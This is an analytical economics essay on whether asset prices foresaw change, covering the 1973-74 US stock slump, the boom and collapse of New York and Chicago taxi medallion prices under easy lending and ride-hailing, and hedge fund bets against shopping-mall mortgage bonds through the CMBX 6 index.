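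Jovanovic dismissed bad news about old technologies as a cause of the slump, arguing that people understand old technologies too well to be so badly surprised by them. But Peralta-Alva cites estimates that place the slowdown in the industries that did not produce IT.

Defenders of the computer explanation can answer that a company's value includes knowledge as well as machines. Laitner and Stolyarov (2003), in *Technological Change and the Stock Market*, take this approach and argue that the national accounts kept counting obsolete machines as good ones, so a large fall in value is compatible with steady investment. Peralta-Alva objects that they fix the saving rate in advance, which rules out the investment boom by assumption. There is little support for another possible defence, that old companies lost monopoly profits to newcomers. Industries became, if anything, more concentrated between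 1974 and 1984, and the earnings of old and new firms did not move in opposite directions.

### Inflation and the discount rate

Both explanations so far concern future earnings, but the discount rate r may have risen too. A dividend D that grows at a rate g forever is worth D/(r − g). If companies pay out half their earnings, a fall in share prices from 19.5 to 7.5 times earnings means that the gap between r and g widened from 2.6% to 6.7%. A three-point rise in the discount rate and a one-point fall in growth would produce roughly that change, even if the computer had no effect.

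Hobijn and Jovanovic's remark that real interest rates rose little does not rule out a rise in the discount rate, because nobody can directly observe the extra return investors demand for risk. Inflation may have mattered too. Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, noted in a 1996 speech that price-earnings ratios had tended to be low when inflation was high, as Elfenbein (2014) recalls in *Irrational Exuberance Turns 18*. This is only a correlation, and in principle inflation should raise future dividends as well as the rate at which buyers discount them. Still, the discount-rate explanation starts out more plausible here, because the whole market slumped, and Vuolteenaho's finding that earnings news dominates applies to single companies measured against the market.

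Taxes are another possible explanation for the collapse. According to Peralta-Alva, McGrattan and Prescott found that taxes and regulation could explain half of it, but Bian later calculated, using the actual path of taxes and investment, that they explain almost none of it.

### Explaining a price after the event

A far-sighted analyst in 1974 could have found some evidence for Hobijn and Jovanovic's argument. Intel had advertised its first microprocessor, a general-purpose computer on a chip, in late 1971 and released a second by August 1972. A French company sold about 2,000 small computers built around such chips over two years, at under $2,000 each. By March 1974 a computer kit cost as little as $440. IT's share of equipment investment was 7% in 1968 and would reach 56% in 1998. Hobijn and Jovanovic write that by early 1973 the prospect of rapid development "should have been clear".

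That is a statement about what investors could have known. The evidence for what they did believe is mostly the fall in prices and its pattern across industries, and the variables used to explain that pattern, IT use in 1996 and market shares in 1998, were not available to anyone in 1974. Blockworks' *Friday Charts*, a markets newsletter, jokes that Hobijn and Jovanovic know investors anticipated the IT revolution because the stock market went down. The joke is unfair to the industry evidence but close to fair about the timing. Intel went public in October 1971, so its shares' performance relative to the market during the slump would test investors' beliefs more directly than the fall in insurance shares does.

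The date of the news is also uncertain. Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999), in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, date the market's decline to the late 1960s, before Intel's chip existed, and say that investors felt the old technologies had either lost momentum or would give way to IT. Hobijn and Jovanovic prefer early 1973 but accept that the news may have come in stages between 1968 and 1974, a range that makes the theory hard to disprove.

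Economists who assume that share prices were right can infer odd facts from them. Robert Hall concluded from share values that companies had lost a substantial part of their capital in 1973 and 1974. According to Trehan's *Evaluating the Stock Market* (2000), Bradford DeLong replied that this replaced one puzzle with another, because Hall's method implied productivity estimates of 8% in the 1960s, 2% in the 1970s and 17% in the 1990s. In separate models that each leave out the other explanations, technology and the productivity slowdown together account for almost half of the fall in share prices, oil for a third and taxes for up to half. These shares can add up to more than the whole fall.

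As a forecast, the slump was partly right about direction, since the firms of 1972 did lose ground to newcomers, most of all in services. But it looks too large. Market value fell 60% relative to GDP between 1968 and 1974, about the fall the juice model gives if every listed company was going to be worthless by the mid-1980s. The firms of 1972 still made up about half of a much larger market in 1998. Even if they had permanently lost half their value in 1985, the model would give a fall of only 31%. The cause of the slump is still disputed, and until that is settled, the lead time of more than ten years is little evidence of foresight, because a slump caused by oil and inflation would have come at the same time.

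Jovanovic did make one forecast in advance. He wrote in 2000 that, if history repeated itself, the next major technology would arrive in 2040 and the IT leaders of the day would then decline, but generative AI arrived almost two decades before that date.

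## New York taxi medallions and their lenders, 2002 to today

A New York taxi medallion, the licence to operate a yellow cab, is a far simpler asset than the American stock market of 1973. Its income comes from fares, and the city publishes a list of sales. But people still disagree about why its price collapsed. Some blame Uber, whose app lets passengers summon private cars, and others blame the lenders who financed medallion buyers.

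New York created medallions in 1937 and sold them for $10 each. According to Bagchi's *A Tale of Two Cities*, a study of medallion sales in New York and Chicago, the number of New York medallions stayed at 11,787 from the 1940s until the 1990s and had reached only 13,587 by 2015. The owner of an "independent" medallion could hold only one and had to drive a minimum number of shifts. "Corporate" medallions came in groups of two or more, and their owners usually leased the cabs to drivers by the day or week. Corporate medallions sold for about $200,000 more because their owners had more freedom.

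### From $200,000 to $1 million and back

A New York taxi medallion sold for about $200,000 in both 1997 and 2002. Rosenthal (2019), who led a New York Times investigation that compiled every sale since 1995, found that the price neared $500,000 in 2006, reached $600,000 in 2008 and passed $1 million before prices started to fall sharply in late 2014. Bagchi's yearly medians, in thousands of dollars, cover the peak and the first two years of the fall. The New York figures start in May 2009.

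| Year | New York, independent | Sales | New York, corporate | Sales | Chicago | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 570 | 88 | 750 | 59 | 173 | 479 |
| 2010 | 610 | 169 | 775 | 105 | 183 | 354 |
| 2011 | 670 | 186 | 950 | 63 | 235 | 372 |
| 2012 | 705 | 107 | 1,000 | 55 | 347 | 507 |
| 2013 | 925 | 58 | 1,200 | 21 | 357 | 361 |
| 2014 | 980 | 50 | 1,175 | 34 | 325 | 89 |
| 2015 | 715 | 16 | 875 | 18 | 252 | 12 |
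| 2016 | 570 | 25 | 625 | 24 | 60 | 30 |

Sales fell before prices did. Between 2011 and 2013, sales of independent medallions fell by more than two thirds while their median price rose 38%. Sales may have fallen partly because the city was preparing to auction new medallions, which gave buyers another way to get one. Judging by the loan figures below, buyers were also running out of money. Prices began to fall in the last three months of 2014, when the quarterly median dropped from $960,000 to $840,000 for independent medallions and from $1.2 million to $950,000 for corporate ones.

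### Why the published averages lagged

The city's sales lists were hard to interpret because they mixed market sales with other transfers. Bagchi counted 3,237 medallions that changed hands in New York between May 2009 and December 2016, of which only 1,163 plausibly went to an unrelated buyer at a market price. The City of New York's *June 2013 Medallion Sales Chart* lists fourteen asset sales of ordinary independent medallions. Seven, priced from $1.015 million to $1.1 million, look like market sales. The other seven were a partnership split, an unexplained sale at $100,100 and five transfers at zero, mostly by owners moving the medallion into a company. The seven apparent market sales average $1.05 million, while all fourteen average $569,000.

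The Taxi and Limousine Commission, the city agency that regulates cabs, had to leave some sales out of its published average. This is harmless when prices are rising, but when they are falling, any rule that excludes suspiciously low prices will also exclude genuine sales at the new, lower price, and the average will stay near its old level. Associations Now (2014) quotes the New York Times as saying that when prices are falling the commission's method is "guaranteed to mischaracterize the market".

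The seven sales that look real in the City of New York's *December 2013 Medallion Transfers* average $939,000, 11% below June 2013. The average for such sales was back at $1.01 million in the city's *June 2014 Medallion Sales Chart* and down to $925,000 in its *August 2014 Medallion Sales Chart*. With five to seven such sales a month, a careful reader could have suspected by August 2014 that prices were falling but could not have been sure.

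The dispute became public that November, when WNYC's *Taxi Medallion Prices Drop 17%* (2014) reported the Times's estimate of the fall, which a commission spokesperson called "speculative" and "misleading". Days later, the commission's chair, Meera Joshi, told the City Council that prices had fallen in both 2013 and 2014 but that it was hard to say by how much, according to CU Times' *Official questions taxi medallions value* (2014). A taxi owners' association then accused the commission of inflating the figures that banks used to make loans. Rosenthal found that earlier, while the city was auctioning medallions after 2004, the prices on its website averaged 13% above the true ones.

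Banks also kept recorded prices artificially high by lending money to the buyers of medallions they had seized, according to The Motley Fool's *NYC medallion values are plummeting* (2015). One medallion sold out of foreclosure for $325,545 in late 2015, less than half of Bagchi's median for that year. Bagchi's figure of a 50% fall by 2016 is therefore probably too small.

Later figures disagree even more. In January 2018 a credit union sold six medallions to a bulk buyer for $185,000 each, according to an article on the website of UTRC, a transport research centre. *October 2018 TLC medallion sales* (Shenwick, 2018) excluded 99 of that month's 106 sales as foreclosures, leaving seven from which to judge the price. Fideres, a litigation consultancy, gives $335,000 for June 2019, although Rosenthal had reported a month earlier that values were down 90% from the peak.

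Medallion prices reached their low during the pandemic. Daus, in *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation*, puts the average at $79,106 in May 2021 and $137,330 a year later. Daus ran the taxi commission during the boom and later worked as a lawyer for lenders, but the figures come from city sales data. The commission gave a price of $200,000 in October 2023 and a range of $90,000 to $200,000 in early 2025 (citymeetings.nyc, *Current medallion values and TLC's role in the market*, 2025). In October 2026 medallions were selling for around $100,000, according to city records cited in *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare* (Nessen and Khalifeh, 2026). That is about half the 2002 price, before adjusting for inflation.

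### What the income could justify

A medallion should be worth the present value of the income it adds. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Fare and Lease Cap Report* (2013) puts the lease income from a corporate medallion at $37,000 a year. In 2004 one cost $313,731, so a buyer earned 11.8% a year from leases alone. At a discount rate of 8%, $37,000 a year forever is worth $462,500, about $149,000 more than the 2004 price.

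By April 2013 the price was $1.1 million. The same $37,000 a year in lease income was a return of 3.4%, and its value at a discount rate of 8% was still $462,500. To justify the price at that rate, lease income would have had to grow by 4.6% a year forever. The city caps what owners can charge drivers for a shift, and between 2004 and 2012 it raised those caps by $10, in exchange for owners taking over card-processing fees. When the city raised fares by 17% in September 2012, drivers kept most of the gain, and a driver's net income rose from $131 to $171 a shift.

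Anyone who borrowed the full price lost money from the first year. The lowest average interest rate that Bagchi records on New York medallion loans between 2009 and 2016 is 3.51%, or about $38,600 a year on $1.1 million.

An owner-driver's earnings did little more to justify the price. Rosenthal describes Mohammed Hoque, a Bangladeshi immigrant who agreed in 2014 to buy a medallion for $1 million. Hoque made about $30,000 that year and could earn $6,400 a month as an owner, so the medallion added about $47,000 a year, which is worth $585,000 at an 8% return. The typical buyer earned about $5,000 a month, so by the same calculation the medallion added $30,000 a year and was worth $375,000. The price Hoque paid made sense only for a buyer willing to accept a return below 5% on a single licence bought with borrowed money.

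The commission treated the price of medallions as evidence that the industry was healthy. Its 2013 report called medallion values a "particularly telling indicator" of the state of the industry and calculated that a buyer in 2004 had earned 19.9% a year, against 5.9% on the S&P 500. But 72% of the buyer's gain came from the rise in the medallion's price. The staff conceded that at some price the income from a medallion would fall below market returns. They saw no sign that the market had reached that point, although by their own figures the income was 3.4% of the price.

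Nobody publishes a comparable lease income for 2026, so it has to be inferred from the medallion price. At 8%, a price of $100,000 corresponds to $8,000 a year forever, or about $22 a day, compared with about $100 a day in 2013. Drivers are not doing well either. Khalifeh (2026), in *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty*, reports a commission estimate that the average yellow cab driver takes home between $40,000 and $58,000 a year before tax, while operating costs have risen about 16% since 2022.

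### Easy lending

Until the early 2000s, a medallion buyer typically made a large down payment and repaid the loan within five to ten years. Lenders then relaxed both conditions. By 2013 many buyers put down nothing, some loans ran for 50 years, and others required only interest payments and could go on forever. The former finance chief of one lender, Lomto Credit Union, told Rosenthal that "we didn't even check their income or credit score".

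These terms can raise medallion prices even if fares don't change. At 5% interest, a driver who can pay $3,000 a month can repay a loan of $283,000 over ten years or $661,000 over 50 years. If the driver pays only interest, the same payment supports a loan of $720,000, or $1.03 million at 3.5%, which is close to the lowest rate in Bagchi's data. The easier terms and lower rate together let the driver bid 3.6 times as much as with the ten-year loan at 5%. The market price rose about fivefold between 2002 and 2014, while drivers' incomes barely changed.

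Fleet owners also pushed prices up. At a city auction in June 2006, when the private price was $350,000, Evgeny Freidman and his associates bid $477,666.50 for each of 54 medallions, overpaying by $6.9 million in total. Freidman had already bought about 100 medallions, which would be worth almost $13 million more as collateral if lenders accepted the auction price as the new standard. He later explained in a speech that this was the plan. More generally, fleet owners borrowed against rising medallion values to buy more medallions (Haggerty 2017).

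Public bodies contributed to the boom. The federal regulator of credit unions, which are non-profit lenders owned by their members, waived its rule that medallion buyers put down at least 20%. The city advertised medallions as "better than the stock market" and took in more than $855 million from selling them and taxing private sales.

Some officials compared medallion prices with the income medallions earned. In 2010, when a medallion sold for almost $700,000, Gary Roth, a policy analyst at the taxi commission, wrote that drivers were taking out loans they could not afford and that the market could collapse. In late 2011, federal credit union examiners wrote a paper on the industry's risks. State examiners also warned of a possible bubble. Their superiors did little. These warnings came three or four years before the crash, from people who had no more information than the lenders.

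### Uber and the fares

According to Bagchi, Uber opened in New York in May 2011 with expensive black cars and added a cheaper service that September. Lyft followed in 2014. Medallion prices kept rising for about two years after Uber arrived, which is the wrong direction for a forecast of disruption. Bagchi notes that taxi revenue peaked in 2013. Medallion prices did not start their lasting fall until the second half of 2014, so they trailed the earnings they should have forecast.

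Bagchi partly defends the buyers. City and state officials were trying to restrain the ride-hailing companies, and nobody knew how strict the rules would be. Professional investors misjudged Uber too. One well-known commentator valued it at $5.9 billion in June 2014, just after investors had bought shares at a $17 billion valuation. Two years later, investors were buying at a $66 billion valuation.

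The Times reported that revenue per yellow cab fell by about 10% between 2011 and 2019, while medallion values fell by 90%. That comparison understates the effect of ride-hailing because the medallion owner, like a shareholder, is paid last. The commission's 2013 accounts illustrate this. In an average shift, passengers paid $332 in fares and tips. The driver paid $123 to lease the cab and $38 for petrol and sales tax, and kept $171.

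If fares fall by 10%, or $33 a shift, and drivers can earn $171 a shift driving for Uber, an owner has to cut the lease by $33 to keep a driver. If the medallion's $37,000 a year comes from two shifts a day, it earns about $51 a shift, and the cut leaves $18. A 10% fall in fares therefore removes about two thirds of the medallion's income. The remaining $13,000 or so a year is worth about $160,000 at a discount rate of 8%, close to the price bulk buyers paid in 2018.

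This is a rough upper estimate of the owners' loss. Drivers bore part of it, since their average earnings fell from $263 a day in March 2014 to $219 in March 2019 after adjusting for fare increases and surcharges, according to the news site Quartz. But owners also lost whole shifts. Uber, Lyft and two smaller companies had more than 80,000 drivers in New York by 2019, and according to the article on UTRC's website, that competition made it hard to find anyone to drive a cab's second shift.

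Bagchi estimated the effect of ride-hailing on medallion prices. Uber did not publish its passenger numbers, so Bagchi used the frequency of Google searches for "Uber" in each city instead, and related monthly medallion prices to those searches, taxi fares, loan interest rates and drivers' wages. On Google's scale of 0 to 100, New York searches rose from 9 in 2013 to 86 in 2016. The equation links that rise to a price fall of about $275,000 for an independent medallion and $400,000 for a corporate one, about four fifths of the actual fall in average prices over those years.

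The equation cannot show that Uber caused the fall. Searches for Uber rose almost continuously, so they would also track anything else that was getting worse for medallions in those years, and lenders were leaving the market at the same time. Bagchi acknowledges that there is no comparison group and that other rules changed. From June 2013, for example, the city licensed a new class of green cabs to pick up passengers outside central Manhattan. The equation also links a rise of one standard deviation in loan interest rates, less than one percentage point, to a fall of about $200,000 in the price, which suggests that the market depended heavily on credit.

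Earlier studies that Bagchi reviews found smaller effects on cab drivers than the medallion crash might suggest. One found that Uber had no effect on taxi drivers' wages. Another found that Uber drivers in five American cities had a passenger for 30% more of their working time than taxi drivers on average, but that the two were about equal in New York, perhaps because so many people there hail cabs on the street. These findings are compatible with the crash, because if drivers can switch to Uber, their pay is partly protected and medallion owners take more of the loss.

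### Lending or Uber?

Rosenthal's strongest claim is that the market would have crashed even without Uber. Nearly all of the hundreds of industry veterans he and his colleagues interviewed, including many lenders, thought so. The loan figures support this view well. At the peak, buyers typically earned about $5,000 a month and paid about $4,500 of it to lenders. Many could keep up with their payments only by borrowing more each time medallion prices rose, so they needed prices to keep rising.

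Some lenders blame the city for letting Uber in with little regulation, and they have an obvious interest in doing so. Fideres, which offers to build models for people who want to sue lenders, finds that bad lending was the basis of the crisis. Quartz concluded that nobody in the industry was innocent except perhaps the drivers.

The collapse in medallion prices can be roughly divided between overpricing and competition from ride-hailing. In 2013, a corporate medallion sold for $1.1 million, but at a discount rate of 8% its income justified a price of only $462,500, about $640,000 less. Ride-hailing then reduced the value justified by income by about $300,000, to $160,000. On these figures, overpricing accounts for about two thirds of the collapse. At a discount rate of 5%, the same medallion was worth $740,000 before Uber's competition and $255,000 after it, and ride-hailing accounts for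 more than half. The split depends on the discount rate, so people who argue about the two causes are also disagreeing about what return a medallion owner should have expected.

The price since the crash is better evidence than the interviews. If easy lending had been the only problem, medallions should have returned to roughly the $200,000 they fetched in 2002, or more after inflation. They have settled at half the 2002 price. ThePricer's consumer cost guide *How Much Does Taxi Medallion Cost?* quotes a broker who says that cash buyers now dominate the market, so scarce credit may explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The lenders could have caused a crash by themselves, but Uber better explains why the price did not recover.

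### Chicago

Chicago is not a clean test, because it had both problems. New York fleet owners and lenders entered its medallion market after 2001, and by 2010 New York lenders financed nearly every purchase there. At a city auction in autumn 2006, Symon Garber, a New York fleet owner, and his partners paid about $80,000 each for 20 medallions. The median price that month was $51,000, and by 2013 it was $357,000.

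Uber came to Chicago in 2011 and launched its cheaper service there in 2013, the year Lyft arrived. In September 2013 the city tried to auction 50 medallions at a minimum of $360,000 and found no buyers. The median price fell only 9% in 2014, but sales dropped from 361 to 89. There were only 12 sales in 2015, and then the price fell to $60,000. The price alone would have given an owner little sign of trouble for a year after buyers disappeared.

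Bagchi estimates that ride-hailing lowered the price of a Chicago medallion by about $320,000, more than the whole $297,000 fall in the median price, so the estimate probably includes some of the effects of the credit collapse. By 2016 Chicago's medallions had lost about 80% of their value and New York's about half, even though taxi revenue had fallen less in Chicago. Bagchi suggests that New York's dense streets protect the value of the right to pick up passengers who hail cabs on the street, and that New York's rules for Uber drivers, which include fingerprinting and drug tests, were stricter. Thin margins in Chicago could also explain the difference. A 2009 study found that owner-drivers there typically had about $2,200 a month left after expenses, so a small loss of fares could leave a medallion with almost no income.

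Chicago medallions were worth $30,000 or less in 2019, and ThePricer gives $25,000 to $32,000 for 2026. Prices in New York and Chicago both ended up well below their levels before the boom, even though the cities had different regulators and very different peaks. This again points to a lasting loss of business as well as a burst bubble.

### Betting against a lender

Investors cannot short a medallion, but those who expected medallion prices to fall could short the shares of Medallion Financial, a New York lender to medallion buyers that had been publicly traded since 1996. *The Uber effect*, published in June 2014 by the financial data company IHS Markit, reports that short sellers had borrowed more than 5% of the lender's shares the week before, a record. The shares had fallen 16% since January.

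That month, independent medallions were still selling for about $1 million and corporate ones for $1.2 million. Medallion prices fell steeply in the last quarter of the year, roughly half a year after the lender's shares, as one would expect given the limits on short selling. But the shares started falling only after taxi revenue had peaked in 2013.

Short sellers were also betting against the company, even though its filings showed an average medallion loan equal to 36% of the medallion's value. IHS Markit pointed out that this percentage depended on the current price and that the company had lent $480 million against 800 New York medallions. That is $600,000 per medallion, at least half the going price, which is hard to reconcile with the 36% figure. IHS Markit thought a return to the 2008 price of $550,000 was a safe assumption and would make the loans look riskier. The median price of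 an independent medallion fell to $550,000 in the first quarter of 2016.

Even the record of 5% is a small bet against the shares. They paid a dividend of 7.1% a year, which short sellers had to pay to whoever lent them the shares. A short seller who was right but two years early would have lost about 14% in dividends alone.

The best-informed lenders and owners were already reducing their exposure to medallions, and this was a better guide to the future than medallion prices were. Medallion Financial had been cutting back its medallion loans for years when its president, Andrew Murstein, went on television in late 2012 and called medallions "little cash cows". By 2012, Progressive Credit Union was selling most of the medallion loans it issued. Companies run by Michael Levine, a New York fleet owner, paid $30 million for 543 Chicago medallions between 2006 and 2008 and sold 529 for $185 million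 between 2012 and 2014. Levine predicted in 2013 that Uber would not affect medallion values at all, and said later that he had no inside information.

### The credit unions and their borrowers

Investors had no way to price most of the risk in medallion loans. Many of the loans belonged to small credit unions, which have no shares to short, whereas pessimists about shopping malls could bet against debt backed by the malls. Three of the credit unions, Progressive, Melrose and Lomto, earned essentially all of their money from medallion loans. Their depositors had little reason to ask what a medallion was worth, because federal insurance protected their deposits.

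The federal regulator closed or merged several of these credit unions in 2017 and 2018. In August 2018 it liquidated Melrose, which Fideres says held as much as $833 million of medallion loans, in what the regulator called the largest credit union liquidation in American history. The failures cost the national credit union insurance fund more than $750 million. If credit unions had sold traded bonds, regulators might have seen the risk in the bonds' credit spreads in 2011. The examiners did warn regulators in their paper, but regulators took no industry-wide action until April 2014, when they sent lenders a letter.

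Borrowers fared worse. By 2019 more than 950 medallion owners had filed for bankruptcy, including 40% of the buyers at the city's last independent auction, in February 2014. Hoque had paid about $400,000 and still owed $915,000. City investigators who surveyed drivers estimated the typical debt at about $500,000, well above the price of a medallion at the time. At least eight drivers died by suicide in 2018.

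Mayor Bill de Blasio declined to fund a bailout for medallion owners. The New York City Council's *Report of the Taxi Medallion Task Force* recommended measures to help them. Courthouse News reported that the state attorney general accused the city of inflating auction prices and costing drivers $810 million. The city eventually set up a debt relief programme. According to ThePricer, the programme caps a borrower's debt at $170,000, which would cancel about two thirds of a $500,000 loan.

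Even the reduced debt can exceed the medallion's value. When borrowers in the programme default, their medallions go back on the market. These resales brought about $170,000 in 2023 but averaged about $135,000 by early 2025, when a lender owed the full $170,000 would have recovered about four fifths of the debt. Investment funds were the largest buyers of distressed medallions, and one of them, MarbleGate, now owns more than 2,000, about 15% of all medallions.

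Many drivers still make heavy payments. In *Driving to death* (Khalifeh, 2026), employees of a Queens company describe contracts under which a driver pays at least $800 a week for three years to own a cab. One driver, who was about $3,800 behind on such a contract, died during a shift in the summer of 2026.

### Self-driving cars

Investors now cite the medallion crash as a warning about AI. Jon Gray, the president of the investment company Blackstone, told investors in 2025 that medallions had gained about 10% a year for 66 years and then lost more than 80% in a few years, according to *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%* in AutoMarketplace (2025), a newsletter about the city's taxi trade. The comparison is a fair warning against trusting a long record of steady returns, but the technology that hurt medallions was a phone app that sent human drivers to passengers, not AI.

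It is very unlikely that the price fell in 2014 because buyers foresaw self-driving cabs. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a ride service without human drivers to the general public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. By then New York medallions had already lost about 90% of their peak value. The lenders, brokers and drivers whom Rosenthal quotes argue about loans and Uber, not about self-driving cars.

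The size of the fall also doesn't fit a forecast of self-driving cars. If buyers in 2014 had suddenly become certain that self-driving cars would take all the income from medallions in 2030, prices should have fallen 29% at a discount rate of 8%. A 90% fall would have been right only if buyers had expected the income to stop within about a year and a half, which is sooner than even enthusiasts about self-driving cars would have predicted.

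Medallion prices rose once driverless taxi service existed. By Daus's figures, they recovered by 74% between May 2021 and May 2022 as passengers returned after the pandemic. In August 2025 New York gave Waymo its first permit to test cars in the city, with a person behind the wheel. Two months later AutoMarketplace reported that medallions had risen from $90,000 to $115,000 in a year. The October 2026 price of around $100,000 is slightly lower, but it comes from a different source, and the difference is small compared with the range of $90,000 to $200,000 that the commission gave for a single period. City of New York figures also show 11% more medallion cab inspections in the first four months of fiscal 2026 than a year earlier, as owners returned stored cabs to service.

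Robotaxi plans have therefore left no visible mark on medallion prices so far, but this is weak evidence about what buyers expect. If buyers became certain today that medallion income would end in 20 years, the price should fall by about $21,000, which is too little to detect from a handful of sales a month. The price could also be flat because buyers are averaging two possible regulatory outcomes. Regulators might let robotaxis compete freely with yellow cabs, which would hurt medallion owners, or require each robotaxi to carry a medallion, which would give owners something that large technology companies need.

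## Shopping mall debt and online retail, 2012 to 2020

Investors who were pessimistic about American shopping malls could buy a standard contract that paid out when the loans went bad, which pessimists about medallion loans could not. From early 2017, several hedge funds used contracts on CMBX 6, an index of bonds backed by commercial property mortgages, to bet that online shopping would make mall owners default. Some of the funds made a great deal of money, nearly all of it after Covid-19 closed the malls in March 2020.

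### How the index works

A commercial mortgage bond is backed by a pool of loans on shops, offices, hotels and other buildings. Investors buy slices of the pool, which carry different credit ratings. A slice takes losses only after they have used up everything below it. CMBX 6 covers 25 of these deals, all from 2012, according to National Mortgage News' *Markit Launches CMBX Series 6*. Each deal counts equally, and each of six slices, from AAA at the top to BB at the bottom, has its own index, under the rules in S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P CMBX Indices Methodology* (2026).

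Every contract has two sides. The buyer of protection pays a fixed yearly premium. The seller of protection pays the buyer when one of the bonds loses principal or misses interest, as Deutsche Bank's *ABS Swaps Disclosure Annex* explains for this type of contract. If the index trades below 100, the buyer also pays the difference at the start, so a price of 90 costs $10 up front for every $100 of cover. BIS's *ABX pricing mechanics* (2008) describes how the market values a sister index on home loans, and the same logic applies here:

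price ≈ 100 + present value of the premiums − present value of the expected payouts

When investors expect larger losses, the price falls, and a protection buyer can sell the contract at a profit before any loan has defaulted.

The pool's weakness was its retail loans. Goldstein and Huang (2019), in *The Real Story Behind the CMBX.6*, put them at 36% of the pool in 2012. The share had risen to 44% by June 2019, excluding loans by then secured by government bonds instead of property. Loans on 37 malls made up only 17% of the pool, and the other retail loans were mostly on strip centres and similar properties. Goldstein and Huang worked for AllianceBernstein, an investment company that was selling protection, so they had a reason to play down the danger, but their description of the pool is the most detailed.

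Their figures show why the bets concentrated on the lower slices. If every retail loan defaulted, lenders lost half of each one, and no other loan defaulted, the pool would lose 18%.

| Slice | Average cushion below it (share of pool) | Retail loans that must default before the slice loses anything |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 30% | All of them would not be enough |
| Junior AAA | 21% | All of them would not be enough |
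| AA | 15% | 83% |
| A | 12% | 67% |
| BBB- | 6.8% | 38% |
| BB | 5.3% | 29% |

Between 1995 and 2017, about 10% of retail loans in such deals defaulted with a loss of more than 3%. Mall loans are large, so one or two bad ones can use up the cushion of a single deal, even though the BB slice looks safe on these averages. Goldstein and Huang expected losses of 4.8% across the whole pool, less than the average BB cushion, but still expected three of the 25 BB bonds to lose everything and three BBB- bonds to lose part of their principal.

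### The bet, 2017 to 2019

Alder Hill, a small New York hedge fund, made its bet against mall debt public in early 2017 and had reportedly put half of its $200 million into the trade, according to the Taipei Times (2018). Analysts at Deutsche Bank and Morgan Stanley recommended the same trade. The BBB- index lost more than 9% in about a month and reached a record low that November, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Burned by Short Trade as America’s Malls Refuse to Die*.

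Some of that fall was a reaction to news that had little to do with these loans. In late February 2017 the department store chain J.C. Penney said it would close about 14% of its stores, and the spreads on the index's BBB bonds widened sharply. IFR reported that only one of the 138 stores the company later named had any link to a 2012 bond deal.

The index then recovered part of its losses in 2018, slipped again that October and rose in 2019, when American unemployment was close to a 50-year low. The loans performed well throughout. By March 2019, seven years after the deals, 1.78% of the pool had defaulted and lenders had lost 0.13% of it. Retailers had gone bankrupt and closed stores in large numbers since 2017, but missed payments by mall owners had not risen significantly, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

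Online shopping had hurt the shops much more than the mortgages. About 22% of American clothing sales were online by 2017. But a mall can replace a failed tenant, at least for a while, and the owners in these deals had on average put up 37% of the property's value themselves, which they would lose before the lenders lost anything. Most defaults on these bonds come when a loan falls due and the owner needs a new one, and many of the mall loans were due in 2022. Lenders had also become more careful. Retail loans made up about 21% of new deals in 2017, down from about 28% the year before, according to GlobalCapital's *Millennial bug*.

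### What it cost to wait

JPMorgan calculated that a $25 million bet against the BBB- index cost more than $60,000 a month, or about 3% a year. Even at that seemingly low rate, the total cost of betting against malls grew the longer an investor held the position.

Suppose a fund bought $100 million of protection in early 2017 at a price of 90. It paid $10 million at the start and $3 million a year after that, so by 2022 it had spent $25 million. To break even at that point, it needed the BBB- bonds to lose a quarter of their principal, equivalent to about six of the 25 bonds losing everything. Even a default in 2022 would not have led to a quick payout. Manus Clancy of Trepp, a data company that tracks these loans, told Commercial Observer's *Daily Double* (2020) that the loss often arrives two or three years after the default, and the premium on that bond continues in the meantime.

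Betting against the BB slice cost more. Its premium was 5% a year and its price in June 2019 was 79, so a buyer who held the position for four years would pay $41 for every $100 of cover. To break even, the buyer needed about ten of the 25 bonds to lose everything. Goldstein and Huang expected losses of $12 per $100. Part of the gap between $41 and $12 reflects disagreement about malls, and part is the sellers' risk premium.

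A fund could still lose money by selling the contract early. If the fund in the first example had sold after two and a half years at the same price of 90, it would have recovered the $10 million but lost $7.5 million in premiums. Traders put down a deposit of at most 10% of the contract's size, so this loss could use up three quarters of the money set aside for the bet.

Alder Hill's own bet lasted about that long. The firm abandoned it in September 2019, and its founder, Eric Yip, closed the whole fund, although some of the fund's other strategies had been profitable. The index crashed six months later.

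Another New York fund, MP Securitized Credit Partners, found Alder Hill's argument convincing in 2017 but stayed out because of the premiums due before 2022. It joined in mid-2018. To cover the premiums, it sold protection on CMBX 7, the index of the following year's deals, whose malls it thought were stronger. That half of the trade paid off quickly, which left the fund with only the bet against CMBX 6, and it lost 37% in 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Icahn’s ‘Beautiful Trade’ Pays Off Early With Malls Shut*.

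This is the pattern in Shleifer and Vishny's model, where a fund with a good idea runs out of money or clients before the price moves in its favor. The same risk also deters some investors from placing the bet. MP's managers agreed with the pessimists for more than a year without adding to the selling pressure, so at least one informed opinion was missing from the price in 2017.

### The pandemic

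The BBB- index hit a record low of 65 on 23 March 2020. In late April it was still near that low and down 29% for the year, so it must have started the year in the low to mid 90s. The cost of insuring the slice, expressed as a yearly spread, rose from 662 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on 2 March to 2,456 on 14 May. Traders held net positions of $9.4 billion in the BBB- slice on 20 March, so a fall of nearly 30 points moved roughly $2.5 billion, on paper, from sellers of protection to buyers.

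The largest winner was the investor Carl Icahn, who had started buying protection only in mid-2019. His company reported a $1.3 billion gain on the bet for the first half of 2020, according to Bloomberg's *Carl Icahn Scores $1.3 Billion Windfall on Bet Against Shopping Malls* (2020). Institutional Investor's *Jason Mudrick’s Big Mortgage Bet Pays Off* put another manager's paper profit at about $150 million on a bet of roughly $500 million. AllianceBernstein and Putnam, the two big mutual fund companies on the other side of the trade, had paper losses.

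MP's fund gained 53% in the first quarter of 2020, recovering most of its 2019 losses. An investment of $100 at the start of 2019 had fallen to $63 by the end of that year and recovered to $96 by the end of March 2020. Investors in the fund had been right about malls, but they still had a small loss after the worst quarter for malls in living memory.

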